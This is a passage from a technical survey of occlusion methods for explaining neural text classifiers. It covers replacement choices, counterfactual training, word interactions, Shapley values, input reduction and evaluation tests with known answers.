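Pham and colleagues raise an objection that even a perfect language model would not remove. The original word is itself among the substitutes. If the language model gives it a probability q, and A is the classifier's average output over all the other substitutes, then

effect = f(x) − [q × f(x) + (1 − q) × A] = (1 − q) × (f(x) − A)

As q approaches 1, the effect approaches zero, however much the classifier relies on the word. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.9793. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the effect of "stepping" can't exceed 0.0207 for any classifier. On the log-odds scale of Kim and colleagues, the limit is looser when the classifier is very confident. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times. The effects of highly predictable words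 stayed near zero each time, although an explanation of a classifier ought to change when the classifier does.

Marginalisation could hide a real fault. Suppose a review mentions the film *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure* and contains no other word that the example classifier uses. The word "excellent" raises the score from −1 to 2, so the classifier labels the review positive. Deletion gives "excellent" an effect of 3 and exposes the error. But a language model trained on text that includes the title might give "excellent" a probability of 0.98. If the review scores −1 with every other substitute, marginalisation gives "excellent" an effect of only 0.06.

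Harbecke had considered predictable words and argued that they add negligible information. His method measures the information a word gives the classifier beyond what the context already implies, so a value near zero is right for a predictable word. But a classifier may not be able to infer the missing word from the context as a language model does, and the example classifier certainly can't. For someone who wants to know which words a particular classifier uses, Pham and colleagues' objection is stronger.

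Excluding the original word from the average would stop the effect from shrinking, since the formula would become f(x) − A. But A would then depend on words to which the language model assigns low probability. BERT's next most probable replacements for "stepping" were "rolling", at 0.0050, and "casting", at 0.0021. "A good rolling stone for director Sprecher" sounds unnatural, so the out-of-distribution problem would return.

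Pham and colleagues also found that Kim and colleagues' main test favoured their own method, marginalisation. Both the test and the method replace words with BERT's suggestions. On SST-2, marginalisation did better than deletion on this test, with an area of 0.492 compared with 0.507 (lower is better). When the test deleted words instead, deletion did better, with 0.424 compared with 0.473.

They then retrained the classifier after deleting the highest-ranked words from every text. If the ranking is good, the retrained classifier should be less accurate. Removing 10% of the words reduced accuracy to 74.59% under deletion's ranking and 76.22% under marginalisation's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The other five comparisons, which deleted a larger share of the words or replaced words instead of deleting them, showed no significant difference. One significant result in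 six is weak evidence that deletion ranks words better than marginalisation, and none of the results supports the opposite claim.

Realistic substitutes were more useful when many words were missing. On average, LIME removes about half of a text at a time. When Pham and colleagues replaced the missing words with the ones BERT rated most likely, LIME improved consistently on several versions of the retraining test, though not in its agreement with human annotators. This fits their finding that deleting one word does little damage. The concern grows with methods that keep removing words, such as input reduction.

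### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues accept that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem but reject the usual argument. They argue that if a trained classifier's probability falls when a word is removed, the removal unambiguously caused the fall. Asking what would have happened if the classifier had been trained on texts with missing words means asking about a different classifier.

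Their own objection is that the explanation doesn't reflect what the classifier learned from data, as people expect it to. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and explains it by replacing each word with the mask token. Every effect then equals the word's score minus the score of the mask token, which never appeared in training. A word with a probability of 0.5 looks positive if the random initialisation gives the mask token 0.3, and negative if it gives 0.7.

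They first compared five replacements by hiding a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measuring accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The mask token and attention masking reduced accuracy the least, although Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because they thought it would obviously cause the out-of-distribution problem. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask token. Accuracy with substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best option.

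However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text is. A language model that replaces half of a favourable review may insert unfavourable words, and a classifier that then labels the review negative may be working properly. The poor result for substitutes may partly be due to this new content.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is called counterfactual training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Both copies have the same label, so the classifier learns what to predict from an incomplete text. When the researchers then hid tokens at random, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and the differences between replacements almost vanished. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On SNLI, for example, it fell from 85.8% to 85.1%.

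Counterfactual training also changed the results of tests that remove words. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most lowered the classifier's probability. A random search found sets that lowered it by an average of 55.8 points after ordinary training and 31.6 points after counterfactual training. They conclude that much of the larger drop occurred because the inputs were strange to the classifier. But a classifier trained to predict from 5% of a text may also learn to use more of the available clues, and so depend less on any one of them.

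The obvious objection to this remedy is that it explains a different classifier. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, raise this objection to F-Fidelity, a method that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before evaluating explanations. They argue that an auditor needs to know about the model people actually use. The objection is decisive if the classifier is already in use. It has less force if the developer uses counterfactual training from the start and deploys the resulting classifier, as Hase and colleagues have in mind. Even then, training does not exactly match explanation, because the training copies lack at least half of their tokens, whereas occlusion removes one word.

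*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea into a general requirement that developers train a model for the interventions they will later use to explain it. Its language model, Steerling-8B, learned to generate text by reconstructing passages in which anything from none to all of the tokens were masked. The model therefore learned that a mask token means there is no information at that position, and a text with one masked word is an ordinary input. Steerling-8B is not a classifier, however, and a BERT classifier could gain the same property only if the mask token also appeared during fine-tuning.

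### Learned masks

A mask can also remove part of a word. Each word gets a number m between 0 and 1, and its embedding e becomes

e′ = m × e + (1 − m) × b

where b is the embedding of the replacement, such as the mask token or the zero vector. At m = 1 the word is intact, and at m = 0 the replacement has taken its place. Because m varies smoothly, a computer can follow gradients to find the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction, with a penalty for keeping too many. This searches for combinations of words without trying each one separately.

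But Harbecke's objection to gradients applies here too, since an embedding halfway between a word and its replacement usually belongs to neither. In the example classifier, if the input for "excellent" can take any value from 0 to 1, "excellent film" stays positive whenever that value is above one third, even though values between 0 and 1 don't correspond to any real text. Learned masks can therefore make the out-of-distribution problem worse, even if the search ends near 0 or 1.

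Hase and colleagues built a version that avoids partial words. It uses gradient descent to adjust continuous numbers that determine which whole tokens to keep, so the classifier only receives texts in which each token is fully present or fully hidden. When both methods used about 1,000 passes through the network, this one did worse than random search on all five datasets in their main comparison. On SNLI, keeping only the tokens it selected reduced the probability of the original prediction by 17.6 points, whereas the best sets from random search slightly increased it. The result applies to their design and number of passes, but it gives little reason to prefer gradients when there is enough compute to test whole words directly.

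### Comparing two replacements

Basu and Chakraborty measure how much the verdict on an explanation depends on what replaces the removed words. They keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest and either delete the rest or replace them using retrieval infill. Retrieval infill fills the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. They compare the result with those for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

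For "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the model's score for "positive" was 0.78, and an empty text scored 0.50. The explanation consisted of "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the other words were deleted, the score was 0.72, so these two words preserved (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. When "a" and "an" replaced the other words instead, the score was 0.61 and the share preserved was 39%. The win rate fell from 92% to 68%.

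Across seven language models and four classification tasks, most of the differences were smaller. On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of cases, with a median gap of 1.7 points. But in 5 of 28 comparisons for explanations based on attention weights, the choice of replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate, and the same model's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than filling the gaps does.

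Comparison with random sets also showed that, under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and explanation method did worse than random choice, which could not be seen from raw scores alone. These tests remove 80% of a text and evaluate explanations from attention weights and gradients, so the gaps may well be smaller when only one word is occluded.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both replacements and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the result. The same check can be applied to single words in occlusion. In "excellent film", deletion and the four substitutes all give "excellent" a positive effect, but the size of the effect differs. In "good film, but very glum", deletion attributes almost the whole prediction to "good", while OLM also gives credit to "glum". An analyst who ran only one of them would not know that the role of "glum" depends on the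 replacement. Agreement does not prove the result is right, because two replacements can share a fault. Checking for that requires a classifier whose important words are already known, such as one trained on texts with planted words.

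## Redundant words, negation and other combinations

A word's occlusion effect depends on the words that remain in the text. This matters most when two words are redundant, or when one word changes what another contributes. The example classifier has a case of each.

### Two hard cases

The review "excellent superb film" has a score of 2. Removing either "excellent" or "superb" leaves the score unchanged, because the other word still adds the 3 points, so each word has an effect of zero. Removing both lowers the score by 3, to −1. The label depends entirely on these two words, yet a coloured display of single-word effects would leave the whole review white.

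"Not good film" has a score of −2. As in the longer review with "8/10", "not" has an effect of −3 and "good" an effect of −1, although adding "good" to "film" alone raises the score by 2. The two effects add up to −4. But removing both words leaves "film", which has a score of −1, so their joint effect is only −1.

These figures are all correct. A zero effect means only that removing the word from that text didn't change the classifier's output, and the classifier may still rely on the word. "Film" also has an effect of zero in "excellent superb film", so removing single words can't distinguish it from "superb". Similarly, the −1 for "good" is the word's effect in a review that also contained "not".

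*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives each word two scores. The necessity score measures how often changing the word changes the predicted label. The sufficiency score measures how often the label stays the same when the word is kept and other words are changed. In "excellent superb film", "superb" is sufficient for a positive label but not necessary, because "excellent" remains without it. Occlusion measures something close to necessity, so it misses sufficiency.

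In "I hate women", a good hate speech detector should treat "women" as necessary, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not as sufficient, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful. Balkır and colleagues found that necessity scores for such identity terms correspond to false alarms on abuse aimed at something else, and sufficiency scores to false alarms on harmless mentions of a group.

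### Measuring an interaction

Two words interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. For words i and j, the interaction is

I(i, j) = s(x) − s(x∖i) − s(x∖j) + s(x∖{i, j})

This equals the effect of i with j present minus the effect of i with j absent. If it is zero, the two single effects add up to the joint effect. For "excellent" and "superb" it is 2 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −3, and for "not" and "good" it is −2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −3. In both cases, one word lowers the other's effect by 3 points. "Excellent" adds 3 points without "superb" and 0 with it, while "good" adds 2 points without "not" and subtracts 1 with it.

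Trained classifiers show both patterns. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) used gradients to estimate interactions between words in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews. The model labelled "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network mostly missed the negation and labelled the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence. In a sentence with several negative adjectives about the same film, the adjectives interacted positively with one another, so each additional one mattered less, as "superb" does after "excellent".

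*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme case. A BERT classifier gave an Italian sentence that opens with a common two-word exclamation a 0.03 probability of being misogynous. Both words are vulgar, and one is a slur against women, but the exclamation doesn't imply misogyny. Removing only the first word raised the probability by 94.7 percentage points, and removing only the second raised it by 79.7. The two rises total 174 points, although no edit can raise a probability of 0.03 by more than 97. The classifier had learned the exclamation as a unit, so each word's effect depended on the other.

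*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) traces how a language model with an unusually readable kind of layer handles negation internally. One feature makes words such as "good" more likely after a negation. It becomes active only when a negation word occurs together with features that favour negative words. The example classifier's "not AND good" term therefore simplifies something that real networks can learn.

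### Removing words together

The most direct remedy is to remove several words at once. This measures the group's contribution to the score, which is 3 for "excellent" and "superb" together and −1 for "not good". It doesn't divide that contribution among the words, and someone has to choose which words to group.

Neighbouring words are an obvious combination to consider. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) argue in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* that explanations should highlight connected passages because the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Even when there is no "not", they add, a reader needs the context to confirm its absence. Their method learns a mask over the text and encourages neighbouring words to have similar mask values. On film reviews, its highlights agreed somewhat better with those of human annotators than occlusion's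 did, scoring 0.473 against 0.432 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Redundant words, however, may be far apart. A reviewer can call the acting excellent in the first line and the script superb in the last, so that no short passage contains both words. Finding such pairs requires testing every pair of words in the review. A review of 120 words has 7,140 pairs, so measuring every single word and every pair takes 7,261 runs, compared with 121 for single words alone. Testing pairs can still miss redundant words, because if three words are interchangeable, removing any two leaves the score unchanged. Testing every group of three would take another 280,840 runs.

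Perhaps only a few of these combinations matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's outputs on every masked version of an input, with minimal error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives one condition for this, which is that the network must not rely on combinations of very many words. Even 3% can be a large number, though, because twenty words have over a million subsets, and 3% of those is more than 31,000.

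*SPEX* (2025) uses this sparsity to estimate the important interactions from a sample of masked texts. In one passage of 128 sentences, it identified the three that together contained the answer to a question. On long inputs, removing the parts it ranked highest changed the output more than removing those chosen by methods that score each part separately.

Even when the analyst knows which words to test, joint removal can miss a negation. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) searched film reviews for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They took each phrase's occlusion effect in an LSTM and subtracted the effects of the negation word and of the words it negated. These scores should separate favourable negations from unfavourable ones, but the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, and the method missed many negations as a result.

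### Shapley values

Shapley values do divide a joint effect among the words, by averaging each word's contribution over the orders in which the words could be added. "Excellent" contributes 3 if it is added before "superb" and 0 if it is added after, so its average is 1.5, and "superb" also gets 1.5. In the other review, "good" contributes 2 if it is added before "not" and −1 if it is added after, which averages 0.5. "Not" contributes −3 after "good" and 0 before it, which averages −1.5.

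| Word | Effect of removing it from the review | Effect of adding it to "film" | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| superb | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| not | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| good | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In each review, the Shapley values add up to the joint effect (3 and −1), but the values in the other two columns do not. Adding each word to "film" on its own gives "not" an effect of zero, which is a problem for any method that tests words in isolation.

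A Shapley value measures a word's average contribution over many partial versions of the review, most of which nobody would write, rather than the effect of one deletion. Deleting "superb" doesn't change the score, even though its Shapley value is 1.5. The values also depend on how many words share the credit. If ten interchangeable words of praise appeared in one review, each would get 0.3, although any one of them would be enough for a positive label.

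*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, calls Shapley values the most complete summary of how a model works, but notes that they are slow to compute and can be hard for users to interpret. The claim of completeness is hard to accept when words interact, because the list of values for a phrase doesn't reveal whether the classifier has learned negation. A classifier that starts at −1, always subtracts 1.5 for "not" and always adds 0.5 for "good" gives "not good film" the same score and the same Shapley values as the example classifier, but it labels "good film" negative.

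Shapley values should find redundant words that occlusion misses, and Brinner and Zarrieß provide some evidence that they do. In a test of how far a prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed, Shapley values scored 0.728 and occlusion scored 0.415. Occlusion may have scored lower because it missed some redundant words that still supported the prediction, but the test doesn't establish this.

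An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of the words, so programs usually estimate the values from a random sample. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, found that when they repeated the sampling with different random seeds, the highest-ranked words often had little overlap, especially in longer texts. They trained a second model to predict the values directly, which was up to 60 times faster and always gave the same answer for the same text, but the user then has to trust both models.

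### Sampling and occlusion

A third remedy keeps the word and varies its surroundings. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, call it sampling and occlusion. A language model suggests new words for the positions around the chosen word, and the method measures the occlusion effect in each of the resulting texts:

effect = average over sampled surroundings of (s with the word − s without the word)

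This method averages over substitutes for the words around the chosen word, whereas input marginalisation averages over substitutes for the chosen word. Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples of the ten words adjacent to the word or phrase and replaced the occluded words with padding tokens. Each sample needs two runs of the classifier, so scoring every word in a 20-word sentence takes 800 runs, compared with 21 for ordinary occlusion.

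Suppose the language model replaces only the word before the one being tested. For "good" in "not good film", it produces "a", "very", "really" and "not". "Good" has an effect of 2 after each of the first three and −1 after "not", so its average effect is 1.25. For "superb" in "excellent superb film", the replacements "a", "this", "truly" and "excellent" give effects of 3, 3, 3 and 0, with an average of 2.25. Both averages are positive, although in the original phrases "good" looked unfavourable and "superb" looked irrelevant.

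Jin and colleagues wanted to compare a phrase with its parts, which requires scoring the parts independently of each other. In the example classifier, the phrase "not good" has an effect of −1. Subtracting the effects of adding each word to "film" gives −1 − 0 − 2 = −3, which correctly indicates that the combination is unfavourable. Subtracting the ordinary occlusion effects instead gives −1 + 3 + 1 = 3, which has the wrong sign because each occlusion effect already includes the influence of the other word.

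The method therefore estimates how a word usually affects the score in contexts that are likely under a language model. Jin and colleagues describe this as a global explanation problem. The −1 is still needed to show what "good" did in this particular review.

Their main test obscures this difference. It compares each method's word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier. For BERT on film reviews, the correlation was 0.63 for sampling and occlusion and 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. For an LSTM the gap was smaller, 0.72 against 0.65. But a linear classifier gives "good" the same coefficient in every sentence, so a method does worse on this test if it correctly shows that "good" lowered the score after "not". A second test used human ratings of phrases, which provide evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. For BERT, the correlation with these ratings was 0.66 for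 sampling and occlusion and 0.41 for ordinary occlusion.

Murdoch and colleagues make a similar assumption when they discuss "used to be my favorite", a phrase from a restaurant and business review site. They consider it a failure that occlusion and several other methods rated "favorite" as negative or neutral, because the word is strongly positive in general. But if the LSTM did give a lower score because the place *used* to be a favourite, occlusion should rate the word as negative, since it measures the word's effect in that phrase.

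Disagreement between the methods can also point to redundant words. Attanasio and colleagues examined an abusive tweet with three vulgar words, which their classifier labelled misogynous with a probability of 0.90. Removing one of these words lowered the probability by 13.4 points, but removing either of the others changed it by less than 1 point. Sampling and occlusion nevertheless gave the three words similar scores of 0.29, 0.20 and 0.26. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that the explanation was unfaithful for the two words whose removal had little effect. But those words may have been redundant, which removing one word at a time can't rule out. Removing all three together would be a better test.

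### Input reduction

If words with small effects are unimportant, removing all of them should leave the words that matter. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which removes the least important word, measures the importance of the remaining words again, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients, having found that this selected the same words as actual removal. To find the shortest remnants, they also explored up to five candidate removals at a time.

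They applied the procedure to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first (SNLI). They shortened only the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence. On average, 2.27 words remained on SQuAD, 2.30 on VQA and 1.50 on SNLI. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

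People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly answered examples per task and gave crowd workers either the originals or the remnants. The workers' score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55.4% to 52.7% when the two were merely compatible. When workers had to choose between a remnant and an equally short random selection of words, they chose each almost equally often.

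In one reduction, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person cannot tell which team the question is about, but the network stayed about 90% confident and kept giving the right answer as more words were removed.

### Is the explanation or the classifier at fault?

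Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the network. Occlusion would correctly give "Broncos" a low score, because the network's answer didn't depend on the word. They think the underlying fault is overconfidence, because nothing in training teaches a network to become uncertain when a question stops making sense. They tested a remedy by training the networks further to make uncertain predictions on remnants. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, while the average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words and people's score on these remnants rose from 31.7 to 51.6.

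Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, dispute that diagnosis. If poor confidence estimates were the cause, pretrained networks such as BERT, whose estimates tend to be better, should leave longer and more sensible remnants, but they didn't. Across six question-answering datasets, the remnants for BERT and a similar network, XLNet, averaged between one and three tokens. On SQuAD, BERT's confidence was higher for the remnant than for the full question in 85% of cases.

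The remnants also didn't seem to reflect quirks of one dataset. Networks trained on other datasets answered them much better than random selections of the same length, closing 46.6% of the gap between random selections and full questions. Training against overconfidence lengthened the remnants but lowered scores on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 2.7 points. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the remnants may contain useful signals that people don't recognise.

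Their evidence weakens the claim that overconfidence is the main cause, but it doesn't show that the networks read questions properly. A network that answers a question about the Broncos without reading "Broncos" may be right for one paragraph but wrong for another. Remnants that work across datasets could also reflect a shortcut that happens to succeed on all of them.

An explanation is wrong if it presents the remnant as the reason for the original prediction. The example classifier labels "not good film" negative. Input reduction removes "film", then "good", then "not", because the label stays negative throughout, and ends with an empty text. This shows the classifier's default label but doesn't explain how it handled "not good". A default answer may also explain part of the SQuAD result, where Longpre and colleagues found that the most common remnant, at 40%, was an empty question. The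 network still had the whole paragraph, and a paragraph may have one likely answer whatever the question.

A word's importance also changes as other words are removed. In "excellent superb film", the effect of "superb" rises from 0 to 3 once "excellent" is removed. Feng and colleagues observed such shifts in a question about a company that won a free advertisement, where "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least after one word was removed. They treat these shifts as a sign of oversensitivity, but a classifier that handles synonyms sensibly will produce them too.

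Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a second input that stays intact. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the classifier receives only the remaining words, but their human experiments cover only the tasks with two inputs. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) uses input reduction to find the causes of a sentiment classifier's errors, and repeats their warning that the method needs meaningful confidence values on unseen inputs. An analyst can partly check this by running the classifier on an empty text before interpreting the last remaining word.

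## Tests of occlusion where the right answer is known

Redundant words and unusual inputs can both make occlusion give wrong results, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Most of these experiments delete words and measure how the classifier's output changes. A few instead use texts or classifiers for which the researchers know part of the answer in advance.

### Why deletion tests favour occlusion

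The usual test deletes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's probability falls. This fall is called comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all but the highest-ranked words, so a smaller fall is better. Hase and colleagues average sufficiency over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

If an explanation consists of a single word i, its comprehensiveness is

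f(x) − f(x∖i)

This test scores each method by the occlusion effect of the word it picks, measured on the probability. Occlusion picks the word with the largest effect, so no other method can beat it, even if every shortened text is out of distribution.

The advantage is not guaranteed for larger groups of words. The example classifier gives "excellent superb film 8/10" a score of 4.5. Occlusion correctly ranks "8/10" as the most important single word, with an effect of 2.5, and gives every other word zero. Removing "8/10" and any one other word lowers the score by 2.5, but removing "excellent" and "superb" lowers it by 3, so occlusion's ranking misses the best pair.

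Harbecke points out more generally that almost any objective measure of an explanation's quality can be used to derive a method that satisfies it perfectly. He first intended his own method, OLM, to evaluate other methods. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) puts the idea into practice by searching directly for explanations with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search keeps a fixed number of promising candidates at each step. Even with only one candidate, it beat LIME, the best of the existing methods in that comparison, and ran more than ten times faster. Anyone who defines quality by these two measures has no reason to use another method, but a high score may then mean only that the method optimised the measure.

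The choice of test can change which method does best. Poerner and colleagues describe a 2017 deletion test on a sentiment LSTM in which occlusion tied for first with two gradient methods, ahead of LRP and DeepLIFT. In Poerner and colleagues' own experiments, which don't score methods by deleting words, LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent. The two studies implemented LRP and DeepLIFT differently for LSTMs, which may also have contributed to the different results.

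### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

For their main test, Poerner and colleagues split documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. The classifier labels each hybrid, and the explanation method picks the word it rates as contributing most to that label. The choice counts as correct if the word comes from a document with the same label. For example, if a classifier labels a mixture of newsgroup posts as electronics, its strongest evidence should come from an electronics post rather than one about religion.

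They used newsgroup posts on 20 topics and positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. For each collection they trained five networks: an LSTM, a GRU (a similar recurrent network), a convolutional network (which detects short phrases), and two networks that combine convolution with recurrent gates.

Their other test uses English grammar. Four recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia sentences each read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the plural comes from "children", although "telescope" is closer to the verb. When the prediction is correct, the highest-ranked word should be the subject.

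In both tests, occlusion either deleted words or replaced them with zero vectors, one word at a time or in windows of seven. With windows, a word's score was the average change over all the windows containing it. LRP and DeepLIFT pass the class score back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to their contributions. DeepLIFT does this for the difference from an all-zero input. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own variant of LIME, runs the classifier on 3,000 extracts of one to six words and fits a linear model to the results.

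The table gives each method's lowest and highest accuracy across the networks.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, zero vector | 61–84% | 60–82% | 85–91% |
| One word, deletion | 61–87% | 54–82% | 79–81% |
| Seven words, zero vectors | 70–93% | 62–84% | 63–65% |
| Seven words, deletion | 70–92% | 77–84% | 66–80% |
| LRP | 84–92% | 79–89% | 86–91% |
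| DeepLIFT | 85–94% | 78–89% | 85–91% |
| LIMSSE | 91–94% | 83–89% | 62–67% |
| Random word | 66–70% | 19–22% | 27% |

The Yelp figures are inflated because, with only two labels, a randomly chosen word is right about two thirds of the time. For the GRU, occlusion with a zero vector scored 80% on Yelp and random choice scored 69%, so occlusion made about a third fewer errors. On the newsgroups, occlusion scored 78% and random choice 20%, so occlusion made nearly three quarters fewer errors.

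For the convolutional network on Yelp, single-word occlusion was worse than random choice, at 61% against 66%. Redundancy may be one reason, as Poerner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that occlusion can lose sensitivity when there are more relevant words than the window covers. Their results fit this, since widening the window from one word to seven raised occlusion's accuracy for the LSTM on newsgroups from 54% to 77% when the words in the window were deleted.

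Another possible reason is the choice of score. Poerner and colleagues measured changes in only the predicted class's score, but with two classes the decision depends on the difference between the scores. They suspect that this lowered the results of LRP and DeepLIFT for some networks on Yelp, and the same reasoning applies to occlusion. For the convolutional network, the better gradient methods reached 95% and 96% when used to explain the probability, which depends on both scores, but only 86% and 87% when used to explain the single class score. Measuring the difference z, as in the example classifier, avoids this problem.

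A small hybrid text illustrates redundancy and a weakness of the test. Suppose "excellent script" and "superb cast" come from favourable reviews, and "good songs" comes from an unfavourable one. The example classifier gives the combined text a score of 4. "Excellent" and "superb" each have an effect of zero, because each makes the other redundant, while "good" has an effect of 2. Occlusion therefore picks "good", which counts as a miss because the word comes from the unfavourable review. But "good" did raise the score, since an unfavourable review can contain praise. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise caution about the absolute accuracies, though they consider comparisons between methods valid.

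In the agreement test, single-word occlusion with a zero vector did about as well as LRP and DeepLIFT. Deleting the word did worse, which Poerner and colleagues attribute to the damage this does to the sentence's structure. Replacing seven words at a time with zero vectors lowered accuracy to 63–65%, slightly below the accuracy of always choosing the last word before the verb. The window size that works best for finding a review's sentiment may therefore work poorly for finding a grammatical subject.

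Occlusion was less reliable when the network predicted the wrong form of the verb. In these cases, the expected answer was any noun that matched the predicted verb in number, such as a plural noun if the network had wrongly predicted a plural verb. Occlusion with a zero vector identified such a noun in 44–50% of cases, LRP in 52–63% and random choice in 12–13%. This expected answer is less certain, because words other than nouns can also cause the error. The result still matters because developers often use explanations to find the causes of errors.

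Both tests check only the highest-ranked word, so they provide no evidence about the order of the rest. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 50 to 150 neurons, and none was a transformer. In Hase and colleagues' later experiments with BERT, zero vectors reduced accuracy more than mask tokens did, so the good result for zero vectors in the agreement test may not carry over to transformers.

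### Planted shortcuts and other diagnostic tests

Another way to know the answer is to put it into the training data. Bastings and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, propose a protocol with three steps:

1. Plant a word in the training texts so that it predicts the label.
2. Check that the trained classifier uses the word.
3. Test whether an explanation method ranks the word near the top.

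Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it gives researchers a controlled standard for what the model relies on, which human annotations can't provide. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) that when an explanation disagrees with human annotations, the cause may be the classifier rather than the explanation.

Bastings and colleagues tested several versions of four popular methods. Some versions that others had dismissed as inferior were better at finding planted words. Knowing which method was used is therefore not enough to predict how well it will do. For occlusion, a test result applies only to the replacement, class and score used in that test.

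The difficulty of the test also depends on what the researchers plant. Occlusion easily finds a single shortcut such as the example classifier's "8/10", but it would miss two interchangeable planted words that appeared in the same text. Input marginalisation understates the importance of predictable words, but planting words at random would not expose this weakness because such words are hard to predict. A fair comparison should include single, redundant and predictable shortcuts.

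Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared methods on several properties at once, using three classification tasks and three types of network. One test measured how well the word scores predict the classifier's confidence. For the transformer, the average errors were as follows, with lower values being better:

| Word scores from | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Tweets (TSE) |
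|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Random scores | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.092 |

Occlusion did better than random scores on all three tasks and slightly worse than Shapley values. On sentence pairs, the gap between occlusion and Shapley values was smaller than the reported variation for either method. Occlusion's largest error on film reviews was 0.306, compared with 0.286 for random scores, so a better average did not rule out large errors. The test also can't establish that a method found the right words, because scores can reflect how confident a classifier is without identifying the cause.

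### Language models as classifiers

Many people now classify text by asking a large language model a question, such as whether a review is positive. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no" can serve as z. Occlusion works as before, but the input now includes the question and any instructions.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a fault in a common test for decoder-only LLMs. The test uses each word's importance score as the probability of keeping that word, sets the embeddings of the dropped words to zero, and measures how much the output changes. A method that gives high scores to many words therefore keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original whether or not the scores are right.

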